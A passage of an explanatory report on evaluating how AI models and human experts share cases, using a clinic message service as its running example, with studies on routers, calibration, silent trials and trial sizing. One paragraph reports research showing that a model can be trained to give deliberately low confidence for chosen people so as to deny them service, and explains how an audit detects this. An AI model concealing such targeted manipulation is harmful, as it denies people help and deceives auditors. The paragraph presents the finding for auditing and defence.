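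The overconfidence is the more worrying finding. Across 15 of the models, for about one test image in ten, the damage shifted the model's internal representation more than usual and the model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence. A system that routes by confidence would not send those images to a person at any reasonable threshold.

### Language-model routers on unfamiliar requests

Routers between language models have a similar weakness, and Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) traced one cause in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. Many routers look up past questions with a similar meaning and pick the model with the best record on them. Torti and colleagues used two collections of benchmarks with about 79,000 questions in total. When the router had already seen questions from the same benchmark as a new question, more than 95% of the 100 most similar past questions came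 from that benchmark.

They then removed each benchmark from the training data in turn and tested the router on it. About 80% of the neighbours then came from a single other benchmark. That benchmark was usually similar in topic or format, but its record was rarely the best predictor of which model would do well. When price didn't count, none of the tested routers beat the single model with the best average record.

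Some routers did beat the best single model once price counted. Torti and colleagues scored each router by the quality of its answers minus a penalty for their cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes. On one collection, the usual lookup scored 0.662, the same as the best single model. Representing each question by a small language model's internal state, instead of by the question's meaning, raised this to 0.701. But restricting the original lookup to past questions with the same answer format, multiple-choice or free-form, produced most of the same gain. Patients' messages are all free-form, so a clinic couldn't expect that part of the gain. A clinic also cares far more about severe errors than about the price of computing, so the comparison without price is the relevant one.

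*SeLMRoute* (2026) likewise found lower accuracy on unseen datasets for every representation it tried, and describes entirely new domains, such as code or logic, as even harder. *FlexRouter* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When it selected ten models for each question from a large pool, at least one of them nearly always had a right answer, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But a patient needs one answer, so the system would still need a way to choose among the ten.

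### "False Floors"

The same problem is more serious in routing for safety, because its purpose is to handle requests that nobody planned for. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers that try to minimise harmful answers by choosing which model should answer a possibly dangerous request. Their main dataset has 44 models' answers to 393 requests in seven categories. They held out whole categories, trained the router on the others, and compared it with single models chosen in two ways. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

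| Models to choose from | Best single model in hindsight | Router | Single model chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The hindsight model is the one that gave the fewest harmful answers on the test requests, so no service could identify it beforehand. Bhatti and Vaddina call its score a false floor. The router looks like a failure compared with this model, but it is slightly better on average than a model chosen on the training categories.

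Routing accounts for little of even that small lead. In 82% to 91% of the tests, the router sent every unfamiliar request to the one model a designer would have chosen in advance, because tuning had made its choice independent of the request. The median difference between the router and that fixed choice was zero.

The router did much better when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in training. It beat even the hindsight model by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and its AUROC for predicting harmful answers was 0.86, compared with 0.65 on unfamiliar categories. A vendor who tests a safety router on a random split could therefore report a real advantage that disappears when users make a new kind of request.

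The size of these effects is uncertain. With two models, the advantage of hindsight was 4.1 points larger on held-out categories than on random splits, but only 1.1 points larger without the copyright requests. With all 44 models, that advantage was 11.3 points when a harmful label from either of two AI judges counted, and 1.2 points with one of those judges alone. Results on three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test the researchers had fixed in advance. On several of the others, some models gave no harmful answers, so hindsight could add little.

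### People whose accuracy changes during the day

In the workshop study that Mou and colleagues cite, radiologists' specificity fell by 11 percentage points between early and late morning, then almost recovered by mid-afternoon. Their ability to find cancers showed no clear change. A router that used their average specificity all day would send them too few cases at 8 a.m. and too many at 11 a.m.

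The workshop used test sets in which a third of the cases were cancers, unlike daily practice. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million routine readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. After adjustment, sensitivity fell from 88.6% for the tenth mammogram in a batch to 85.9% for the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) found the same pattern over the day, with small differences.

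American radiologists seem to drift the other way. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that the odds of calling a woman back rose with every hour in a study that, according to The Hospitalist, covered 97,671 mammograms. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that 26 radiologists gave slightly more suspicious scores later in the day. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts. A clinic therefore can't rely on a correction for tiredness that was worked out for another clinic's staff.

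Routing can change how well people perform. Backmann and colleagues suggest that sensitivity falls partly because of the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of positive cases when such cases are rare. A radiologist working alone on all the mammograms that software scored as low-risk sees cancer even less often than usual, so her past record may overstate the share of cancers she will find.

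Mou and colleagues propose a router that follows these changes. One version has a separate deferral output for each point in a working session. Another uses a network with a memory, and its inputs are the case and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known answer. In the main test, simulated experts labelled small photographs, and their accuracy changed in the same way as that of three real annotators. The version with a memory raised the accuracy of the whole system from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

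On chest X-rays, the system's average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The expert in this test was also simulated. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of decline from a study of radiology residents over a working week, then exaggerated it to make differences between methods visible.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the version with a separate output for each time point did about as well as the one with a memory. A clinic could probably get much of the gain from a table of its nurses' accuracy by hour of shift. Recent answers mattered more when an expert departed from the pattern, but even when the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points, using those answers added only about 0.6 points.

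Such records can also do harm. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use them to monitor individual workers. When the router rates a nurse as unreliable, it sends more cases to the model, which reduces human oversight just when the model may also be wrong.

### Records that earlier routing has shaped

A router gets evidence about a nurse only from the messages it sends her. If it stops sending her messages about chest pain after she makes a run of errors, she can't show that she has improved, and its low estimate of her accuracy may last for years. The router also lacks evidence about how well the assistant handles the messages it keeps, because nobody checks most of them. If the clinic retrains the router on those records and counts every unchallenged answer as right, the training data will include the 28 missed urgent messages from the opening example as good decisions.

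*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a router designed for settings where the available experts can change from one case to the next. The router updates after each case, but it gets feedback only on whether the handler it chose was right. To keep gathering evidence about the other handlers, it sometimes picks at random from those available.

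They prove that the router's total excess loss, compared with the best fixed rule of the same simple type, grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of cases. The guaranteed limit on average excess loss per case therefore shrinks as cases accumulate, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. The guarantee also assumes that the relation between a case and its right answer stays fixed. Because it compares the router with a single unchanging rule, it gives little indication of how quickly the router will catch up if the best rule changes halfway through the year.

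Random routing is also hard to defend when a patient has chest pain. A clinic can get similar evidence more safely by having a nurse also read a random sample of the messages the assistant keeps. This takes nurses' time, but no patient gets a worse handler because of it.

### Patients who bear more of the errors

The overall miss rate can stay low while the rate for one group of patients is high. Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 messages, including 20 of the 200 urgent ones, come from patients writing in a second language. With the original router, the assistant misses 4 urgent messages. Suppose all 4 come from this group, and nurses read 8 of the group's urgent messages and miss 5% of them. The clinic then misses 22% of the group's urgent messages and 2.4% of everyone else's, but its overall miss rate is still 4.4%, within the surgeons' limit of 5%.

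Deferring one group's messages more often can also be unfair. If the router defers 40% of the group's messages and about 12% of the rest, nurses still get 1,500 messages, but patients in the group wait for a nurse more than three times as often. If the assistant abstains and nobody takes the case, the patient gets no help. Montreuil and colleagues list unequal error rates among the risks of deferral, and the experiment with offensive tweets produced an example.

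A stricter form of calibration, *multicalibration*, requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups as well as overall. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* describes a practical check in which an auditor trains a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence is misleading for some kinds of cases. The auditor still has to find out which patients are affected.

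Unequal abstention can also be deliberate. Rabanser shows that an organisation could train a model to give artificially low confidence for chosen people and use this to deny them a service, while the model's accuracy stays high. An auditor can detect this because the model will be right about those people much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser combines this test with cryptographic proofs, so that the organisation can't show the auditor one model and use another. The test works only if the auditor's cases include the people targeted.

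### Noticing a change

*Shift detectors* compare new cases with old ones. At the clinic, a detector might measure how far each message is from the nearest messages in the training data. It could flag messages about the new drug, but it could not detect that a nurse is tired, and it will also flag harmless changes such as a new appointment form.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence can't serve as the detector, and suggest using its internal representations instead. But in their own results, these representations changed less under damage in models trained on satellite images than in models trained on ordinary photographs, even though the satellite models lost just as much accuracy and were more overconfident. A detector that relies on such changes may therefore be weakest on the most overconfident models, where it is most needed.

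The clinic can get another warning without using any more of the nurses' time. The assistant can draft an answer to every deferred message, and the software can compare the draft with the nurse's decision without showing it to her. Originally, nurses would correct the assistant on about 34 urgent messages a month. After the change in the opening example, they would correct it on about 11, a drop that would almost never happen by chance. But this comparison covers only deferred messages, so if the new drug led to 24 confident misses among the messages the assistant keeps, nurses would still correct it on about 34.

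Only an audit of kept messages can find those errors, and audits are slow when errors are rare. After the change in the opening example, the 8,500 kept messages include 28 missed urgent ones. A random sample of 300 has a 37% chance of including none of them. A sample of 900 reduces that chance to 4%, but the nurses can handle 1,600 messages a month and already get 1,500. With room for only 100 more a month, they would need nine months to read the sample. By then the clinic would have missed about 205 more urgent messages than under the original policy.

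If half of the kept messages are about appointments or parking and none of those are urgent, auditing only the other half takes half the time. The clinic should still check some of the appointment and parking messages, since a patient may mention a fever while asking about an appointment. It could also look for patients who went to an emergency department soon after the assistant classified their message as routine.

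### Repairing the router

Recalibration helps with some changes. In the winter outbreak, the clinic could double the assistant's odds that a message is urgent, if urgent messages still look the same. It would need to estimate the new share of urgent messages from a random sample of all incoming messages, because the ones nurses read are urgent far more often than the rest.

Adjusting a model's confidence using old data is much less useful. Lehmann and colleagues tried temperature scaling, using 400 clean images from each dataset. For the models trained on satellite images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at the third level of cloud was 40 percentage points both before and after. Averaging five versions of a model's final layer helped somewhat, though it made at least one model worse under the heaviest cloud. A different kind of final layer roughly halved the gap under severe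 cloud but tripled it on clean images. A service would have to decide how much everyday reliability to give up for protection against a change that may never happen.

After a model update, the clinic should rerun the whole policy on a fixed set of past messages and set the thresholds again. It first needs to know how much the results vary without an update. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran 14 models on 294 questions twice without changing anything, and 5.37% of the results differed. At that rate, the results for about 11 of 200 urgent test messages would differ between two runs of the same model. The clinic could run the old model twice, then check whether the update changes more results than the repeat run did and whether most of those changes are for the worse.

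The test set also needs unusual messages. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their models by calibration and found that the order on clean images had almost nothing in common with the order on cloudy images. Holding out whole categories, as Bhatti and Vaddina did, gives a rough idea of what will happen when a new category arrives.

### A safe default

When a detector raises an alert or a test fails, the service needs somewhere to send cases while people investigate. If it can only choose among language models, the single model with the best record is a strong default, because routers did not reliably beat it on unfamiliar requests.

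A simple router makes it easier to know when to use the default. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* assigned one model to each type of task in advance. Routing with this fixed table got 262 of the 294 questions right, compared with 245 for the best single model, at less than half the cost. If a message's type is not in the table, the software can send it to the default. A router that looks up the most similar messages always finds some, even if they are very different from the new one.

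Sending every unfamiliar message to a nurse can overwhelm the queue. If a new kind of message makes up 5% of the clinic's total and the assistant had been keeping all of it, sending those messages to nurses would raise their load to 2,000 a month, 400 more than they can handle. The backlog would grow every month and delay urgent messages of familiar kinds too. To make room, the clinic could let the assistant keep at least 400 of the familiar messages a month, choosing those where nurses add the least. The clinic should decide in advance which messages those would be.

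## Testing a routing policy on records and in trials

After a clinic has chosen a router, its thresholds and a default, it can still only predict how the whole policy will work. It can check that prediction in four steps, each slower and more expensive than the last.

1. *Past records.* The clinic runs the policy on old messages with known outcomes, including some from other clinics and from a later period than the training data.
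2. *Silent running.* The router and the assistant process live messages, but staff don't see the results and care continues as before.
3. *Staged release.* A few sites start to use the policy, at first with nurses reading everything the assistant keeps.
4. *Randomised trial.* Chance decides which patients or clinics get the policy, and researchers compare what happens to them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends much the same order for software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, and adds a stage of monitoring after release.

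Few medical AI products reach the last step. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They found registered prospective trials for 2.5% of the devices, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). They relied on automated searches and links in the agency's documents, so they may have missed some trials.

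### A silent run that failed

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. It did well on past records. From August to December 2020, researchers in Toronto recorded its predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors treating those patients.

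| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same patients, image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent run, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent run, the model classed every kidney as obstructed. This gave it perfect sensitivity, so reporting sensitivity alone would have hidden the failure. The new patients were younger than the earlier ones, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the failure came from a difference in file format. The researchers had trained the model on JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to 0.84.

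The threshold was still wrong after that repair. The researchers had set it for a sensitivity of 90%, but the model's sensitivity was now 99%, and it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the kidneys without an obstruction. If this model had been a router, surgeons would have received far more cases than planned. A test on past records would probably have missed both faults, because the old images had all gone through the same processing.

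Many silent trials check less than this one did. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent trials. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is now writing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

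A staged release is the first chance to see how nurses treat deferred messages and how long the queue gets, because during a silent run, however thorough, the policy doesn't change who handles each message. Before the release starts, the clinic should write down how many missed cases or late answers would end it. If several clinics are going to adopt the policy anyway, starting them in random order makes the release a randomised comparison with little extra work.

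### What to measure

The main measure is the total harm from the whole system. The clinic adds up the harm from misses, false alarms and delays, plus the cost of nurses' time, across every message that arrives, using weights it fixed before the test. Three other measures help to explain the total:

- *Missed cases among those kept.* These come from an audit of kept messages.
- *Results by patient group.* Each group needs its own miss rate and waiting time, with a confidence interval.
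- *Time to help.* The clock starts with the patient's first message and stops when someone able to decide has dealt with it. Patients who give up waiting stay in the count.

Many papers on deferral instead report accuracy on the cases the model keeps, and that figure can improve while patients do worse. In the earlier queue example, nurses got 1,500 messages a month, and 61 urgent messages were missed or answered late. The assistant missed only 4 of those. Suppose the clinic makes the router more cautious, so that nurses get 1,580 messages. The extra 80 include 2 urgent ones, one of which the assistant would have missed.

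The assistant now misses 3 urgent messages instead of 4, so a report covering only the messages it keeps would show a quarter fewer misses. But the nurses' queue is almost full, and they answer about 88 urgent messages late. The total number of urgent messages missed or answered late rises from 61 to about 91. The clinic would see this increase only if it also counted the deferred messages and timed the nurses' answers.

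### Comparing policies at the same budget

One router can look better than another because it hands over more cases. A fair comparison therefore gives every policy the same number of handovers, preferably the number the receiving handlers can manage. It also includes three reference points. Comparing the router with random deferral shows whether it chooses cases better than chance. Comparing it with the best single handler shows whether routing improves on giving that handler every case. Comparing it with an oracle, which assigns cases using hindsight about who would have been right, shows how much improvement remains possible.

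Ignoring delays, the clinic's router misses 8.8 urgent messages when nurses read 1,500 messages. Random deferral of the same number misses 35.5, and the assistant alone misses 40. An oracle would send nurses all 40 urgent messages that the assistant would miss, and nurses would miss 2 of them. The router therefore achieves about 80% of the oracle's improvement over random deferral. Nurses would miss 10 if they read all 10,000 messages, but that should be compared separately because it requires many more readings.

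To choose the best single handler, researchers usually pick the model with the highest score on the test questions, then compare it with the oracle on the same questions. The usual confidence interval ignores the possibility that another model might have come first on a different set of questions. To address this, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, compute an interval for the oracle's accuracy and one for each model's, wide enough that all of them hold together 95% of the time. They then use the least favourable combinations of the intervals' endpoints to bound the gap between the oracle and the best model.

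The correction can be large. In tests of eight small open models on four benchmarks, the oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 percentage points on one set of science questions. The usual interval for that gap was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected interval was 1.6 to 18.1 points.

Across the four benchmarks, the gap ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best router closed only 7.5% to 14.4% of it, a gain of 1.4 to 2.6 points. When Shihab and colleagues also allowed for having picked the best of eleven policies, they could not rule out a gain of zero on any benchmark. Each benchmark had only 200 to 300 questions, too few to confirm gains of that size. A clinic that tries ten routers and reports the best one has the same problem, and the simplest remedy is to test that router again on messages that weren't used to choose it.

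Part of an oracle's lead is luck because the usual oracle gets credit whenever any model happens to be right, as with the multiple-choice questions in LLMRouterBench. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) proposes a fairer ceiling, the score from choosing the model most likely to answer each question correctly.

Chen estimated those chances from 30 answers by each of 11 open models to every question. If luck is independent across models, the usual oracle scored 0.4 and 3.5 points above the fairer ceiling on two sets of maths questions and 5.1 points above it on a set of hard science questions. Luck therefore made up only a small part of the oracle's score in these tests, though the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary little. A nurse cannot judge the same message 30 times without being influenced by earlier judgements, so an oracle that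 includes people will always contain some unmeasured luck.

### A router's ranking and its threshold

A router can perform badly because it ranks cases poorly or because its threshold is in the wrong place, and the remedies differ. The Toronto model needed a new threshold after its ranking had recovered. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RouterXBench, which measures ranking and threshold placement separately. In the main tests, a router chose between the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the large model GPT-5.

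For ranking, RouterXBench uses the AUROC of the router's score for predicting whether the small model will be right. This does not depend on any threshold or on how good the large model is. It then measures the results of routing in three ranges:

- When the budget is tight, it averages the system's accuracy over all thresholds that send at most 25–30% of questions to the large model.
- When accuracy matters most, it finds the thresholds that capture 85–95% of the large model's advantage and reports the average share of questions that can stay with the small model.
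- Between these ranges, it again averages accuracy.

Wu and colleagues' router, which reads the small model's internal state, had an average AUROC of 0.69 on familiar kinds of question and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones. The next best router scored 0.59 and 0.55. When the budget was tight, this difference in ranking hardly affected accuracy, and each of the seven routers averaged between 75.3% and 78.0% on familiar questions.

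The high-accuracy range is the relevant one for a service that wants to avoid harm. To capture 90% of the large model's advantage, the best router could leave 18.5% of familiar questions with the small model, and the runner-up 15.2%. Random routing would leave about 10%, because it would have to send 90% of the questions to the large model. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a large improvement in ranking even if its router avoided fewer than one in ten of the handovers a clinic would make with random routing.

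Wu and colleagues also show that the ranking of routers can reverse as the threshold changes, even when the share of questions sent to the large model stays between 20% and 40%. A clinic whose nurses can read 12% of messages should therefore compare routers at 12%, then check slightly lower and higher shares in case staffing changes. This AUROC also doesn't measure whether the nurse would do better than the model on the messages she gets.

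### What the records leave out

Suppose that last year a nurse read the message from the woman with the sore calf and called her in, and a scan found a blood clot. The record shows that the nurse was right but not what the assistant would have done, which the clinic can easily find out by running the assistant on the old message today. But if the assistant had handled the message itself, the clinic would have no nurse's decision, and a nurse who judges the message a year later, without other patients waiting, might decide differently than she would have at the time.

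A second gap is harder to fill. If the assistant told the woman to rest and she never wrote again, nobody knows whether she had a clot. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the *selective labels problem*: past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. If the clinic scores a new policy only on patients whose diagnosis it knows, most of them will be patients whom someone had already taken seriously.

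The same paper proposes randomising whether a person sees the AI's recommendation, with the person always making the final decision. This experiment directly compares people's decisions with and without the AI, and it also gives upper and lower limits on how well the AI would do alone. It suits services where the law requires a human decision.

People's choices also reflect things they didn't write down. A nurse may have called the woman in because she sounded frightened on the phone. Patients whom nurses called in then differ from the others in ways missing from the records, and a simple comparison of the two groups will be wrong. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) assumes a limit on how much these unrecorded reasons could have changed people's choices, then looks for a routing policy that does well even in the worst case within that limit. The clinic can't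 learn the right limit from the data, so it should try several and see whether its choice of policy changes.

Finally, records of nurses reading an ordinary mix of messages can't predict how well the nurses will do on deferred ones. Deferred messages are harder, and they may also come in long runs of the same kind, which *Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns may lower people's accuracy.

### Direct estimates where both decisions exist

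In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues show what a service can still learn from such records. Their method depends on whether the model's answers are available for the deferred cases.

When both the person and the model have made a decision on each deferred case, the service can compare the two directly. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafted a hidden answer to each of the 1,500 messages that went to nurses, and a panel later established the right answers.

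| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 1,170 | 60 |
| Assistant wrong | 210 | 60 |

Handing over these messages corrected 210 errors and introduced 60. The net gain is 150 right answers, or 10 percentage points on the deferred messages. Across all 10,000 messages it is 1.5 points. The two figures are always related in this way:

gain for the whole system = share of cases deferred × average gain on deferred cases

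Palomba and colleagues stress the larger figure because it measures the effect of deferral on the deferred cases. The smaller one shows how much the whole service gained. Readers need to know which figure is being reported, since a router that defers 2% of cases could produce a 10-point gain on those cases while improving the whole service by only 0.2 points.

One study tested seven deferral methods on four real datasets and one synthetic one. When the model kept 90% of cases, handing the other 10% to people raised accuracy on that 10% by 26.5 percentage points for everyday photographs and 29.5 points for offensive tweets. For galaxy photographs, handing cases to people lowered accuracy in most settings, because the people were worse at the task than the model.

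Direct estimates can also show who benefits. On chest X-rays, with the model keeping 80% of cases, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for male patients. The gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant, and Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women. That conclusion is too firm, because only about 175 of the roughly 880 test images were deferred, and splitting those by sex leaves few in each group. A service that finds such a pattern should test the difference between the groups directly and collect more cases before changing its policy.

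### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Sometimes the model's answers to deferred cases aren't available, perhaps because an outside auditor can't get them from the company. Each case then has only one decision, but the service can use a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just above and just below the threshold. The two groups are nearly alike except that a person handled one and the model handled the other.

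Suppose the clinic's router scores each message from 0 to 100 and sends those scoring 70 or more to nurses. The assistant was right on 328 (82%) of the 400 messages just below 70, and nurses were right on 360 (90%) of the 400 just above. Sending a message near the threshold to a nurse instead of the assistant therefore raises accuracy by an estimated 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13. A more careful analysis would fit a line to the results on each side and compare the two lines at 70, because difficulty changes with the score even over a short range.

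This estimate helps the clinic set the threshold. If an error does 100 units of harm, a gain of 8 points is worth 8 units per message. If the nurse's time and the wait count as a loss of only 5 units, the clinic should lower the threshold a little and hand over more messages. At the best threshold, the gain equals the loss from the handover. Palomba and colleagues consider only accuracy, so they expect the gain there to be close to zero.

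The estimate is not reliable for messages that score far from 70. At a score of 20, the assistant may be confidently treating a heart attack as indigestion. The records don't show whether a nurse would catch most of those errors or make the same ones, because no nurse has read messages with that score. At a score of 95, the records don't show how much harm, if any, the nurses are preventing, because there are no answers from the assistant to compare with theirs. The errors at low scores matter most for a safety case, and finding them requires an audit of the messages the assistant kept.

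Comparing clinics with different thresholds can widen the range of scores studied. If one clinic uses 60 and another 80, messages scoring between them go to the assistant at one clinic and to nurses at the other. The comparison covers that range if any other differences between the clinics stay the same across it. A single clinic could also randomly assign non-emergency messages to the assistant or a nurse when they score within a few points of its threshold, where neither choice is clearly better for the patient.

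The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. This assumption fails if patients learn which words get a nurse and use them, or if nurses try harder because they know that the model has deferred. Palomba and colleagues recommend three checks. The number of messages should not jump at the threshold, and neither should anything that deferral can't affect, such as patients' ages. An analysis at a made-up threshold, such as 50, should also find no effect. Failing a check is a good reason to doubt the assumption, but passing all three does not prove it. The method also needs many cases near the threshold. On the real datasets, most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates of the effect at the threshold were not statistically significant.

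### Designing the trial

Researchers first have to decide what to randomise. Randomising patients within one clinic is simplest, but all the patients then share the same queue for nurses. If the policy sends nurses fewer messages, patients in the comparison group also get faster answers, so the trial will understate the benefit. If the policy overloads the nurses, both groups suffer and the trial will understate the harm. Palomba and colleagues' methods also assume that one case's result does not depend on where other cases are sent, which is false when cases share a queue.

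Randomising whole clinics avoids this but requires more patients, since patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. A single clinic could instead switch between policies from week to week in random order, as long as the queue clears before each switch. Randomising clinicians, as the English depression trial did, still leaves a shared queue if their patients join the same waiting list for therapy.

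Both groups should have the same resources, unlike in that depression trial. To test matching alone, a trial could fund 300 intensive courses per 1,000 patients in each group and have the algorithm choose who gets them in one group and clinicians choose in the other. In the message clinic, both groups would get the same nursing hours. If managers also want to know whether extra hours would help, they need a third group.

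Everyone should be followed for the same length of time from the day of randomisation, whether or not their treatment has finished. People who drop out or never reach a handler should still be counted in the group they were randomly assigned to. Otherwise, a policy's results could look better because the patients it serves worst have dropped out.

For each case, the trial should record which handler the router chose, which one the patient got and when. The main analysis compares the groups as randomised, because staff ignoring the router is part of how the policy works in practice. Records of how often staff followed the router can help explain a disappointing result. If they follow it for only 70% of patients and it helps nobody else, a benefit of 7 percentage points among those patients averages 4.9 across the whole group, and the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect it.

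### Randomising again at each step

A trial of a whole stepped programme can't show which step helped, the self-help or the therapy. To find out, researchers can randomise patients more than once, in a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART). They first randomly assign patients to different low-intensity treatments. After, say, eight weeks, they randomly assign those who have not improved to different next steps.

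*Statistical design and analysis in trials of proportionate interventions* (Candlish, Teare and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 44 reports and protocols, published from 2010 to 2015, for trials that changed treatment according to need. Thirty-seven covered stepped care, and most concerned mental health. Six of the stepped-care trials included some analysis of the steps, but only one made evaluating the separate steps a key objective.

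That trial included 3,851 people with whiplash injuries. Researchers first randomised emergency departments to give patients either a special advice booklet or usual advice. Three weeks later, they randomised patients who still had symptoms to either one advice session with a physiotherapist or up to six sessions. This design let them measure the effect of each step and whether the booklet changed the effect of the physiotherapy.

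Candlish and colleagues note that later steps have fewer patients because some have recovered, so a trial has to plan for this from the start. In the earlier example, only 300 of 1,000 people with depression reached the second step, where 40% recovered. A trial that randomised those 300 between two kinds of therapy would reliably detect a difference only if one therapy raised recovery from 40% to at least about 56%. Withholding the next step from people who need it can also be unethical, in which case the trial should compare two active treatments.

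Candlish and colleagues excluded 27 trials from their review because the reports did not clearly define when treatment changed or the rules for changing it. Sometimes the rule was just a professional's opinion. Other services can't copy a routing policy defined that loosely, and nobody can tell whether staff followed it. A report of a routing trial should give the router's exact version, its thresholds, the capacity of each receiving handler and the rule for a full queue.

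### How many patients a trial needs

For two equal groups with outcomes *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

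| What the trial has to show | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Improvement rises from 45% to 52% | 795 |
| The same, randomising clinics with 50 patients each | 1,575 |
| The same as the first row, but staff follow the router for 70% of patients | 1,600 |
| A serious harm falls from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 | 47,000 |
| A serious harm of 1 per 1,000 does not rise by 20% or more | 390,000 |

The second row multiplies 795 by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and *r* is the correlation between patients in the same clinic, here 0.02. The last row assumes the two policies are equally safe. Most trials of stepped care are much smaller than any of these. The median trial in Candlish and colleagues' review had 236 patients in total, enough to detect a rise from 45% to about 63%.

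A trial large enough to show that more patients improve is therefore usually far too small to show that serious harm has become rarer. Detecting a halving of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people takes a trial roughly the size of the MASAI screening trial, which had about 53,000 women in each group.

The clinic needs fewer patients if it measures missed urgent messages instead of the injuries they lead to. Again ignoring delays, the assistant alone misses 20% of urgent messages and the routed service misses 4.4%. To detect that difference, a trial would need about 65 urgent messages in each group, or some 3,300 messages of all kinds per group, provided experts read every message to find the urgent ones. Comparing the routed service with nurses who read everything and miss 5% would take about 19,500 urgent messages in each group, or nearly a million messages of all kinds per group. No clinic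 could run a trial that large, so the clinic would have to choose between those two policies mainly on cost and waiting time.

Small tests often find no misses, but that doesn't prove a policy is safe. If a test of *n* independent cases finds no misses, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true miss rate at about 3/*n*, because a policy with that miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no misses in the test.

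Suppose nurses check a random 300 of the 8,500 messages the assistant keeps each month and find no missed urgent ones. The true rate could still be 1%, or 85 missed urgent messages a month, which is more than twice as many as the assistant would miss with no router. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the nurses would have to check 3,000 messages and find no misses, and there could still be eight or nine misses a month.
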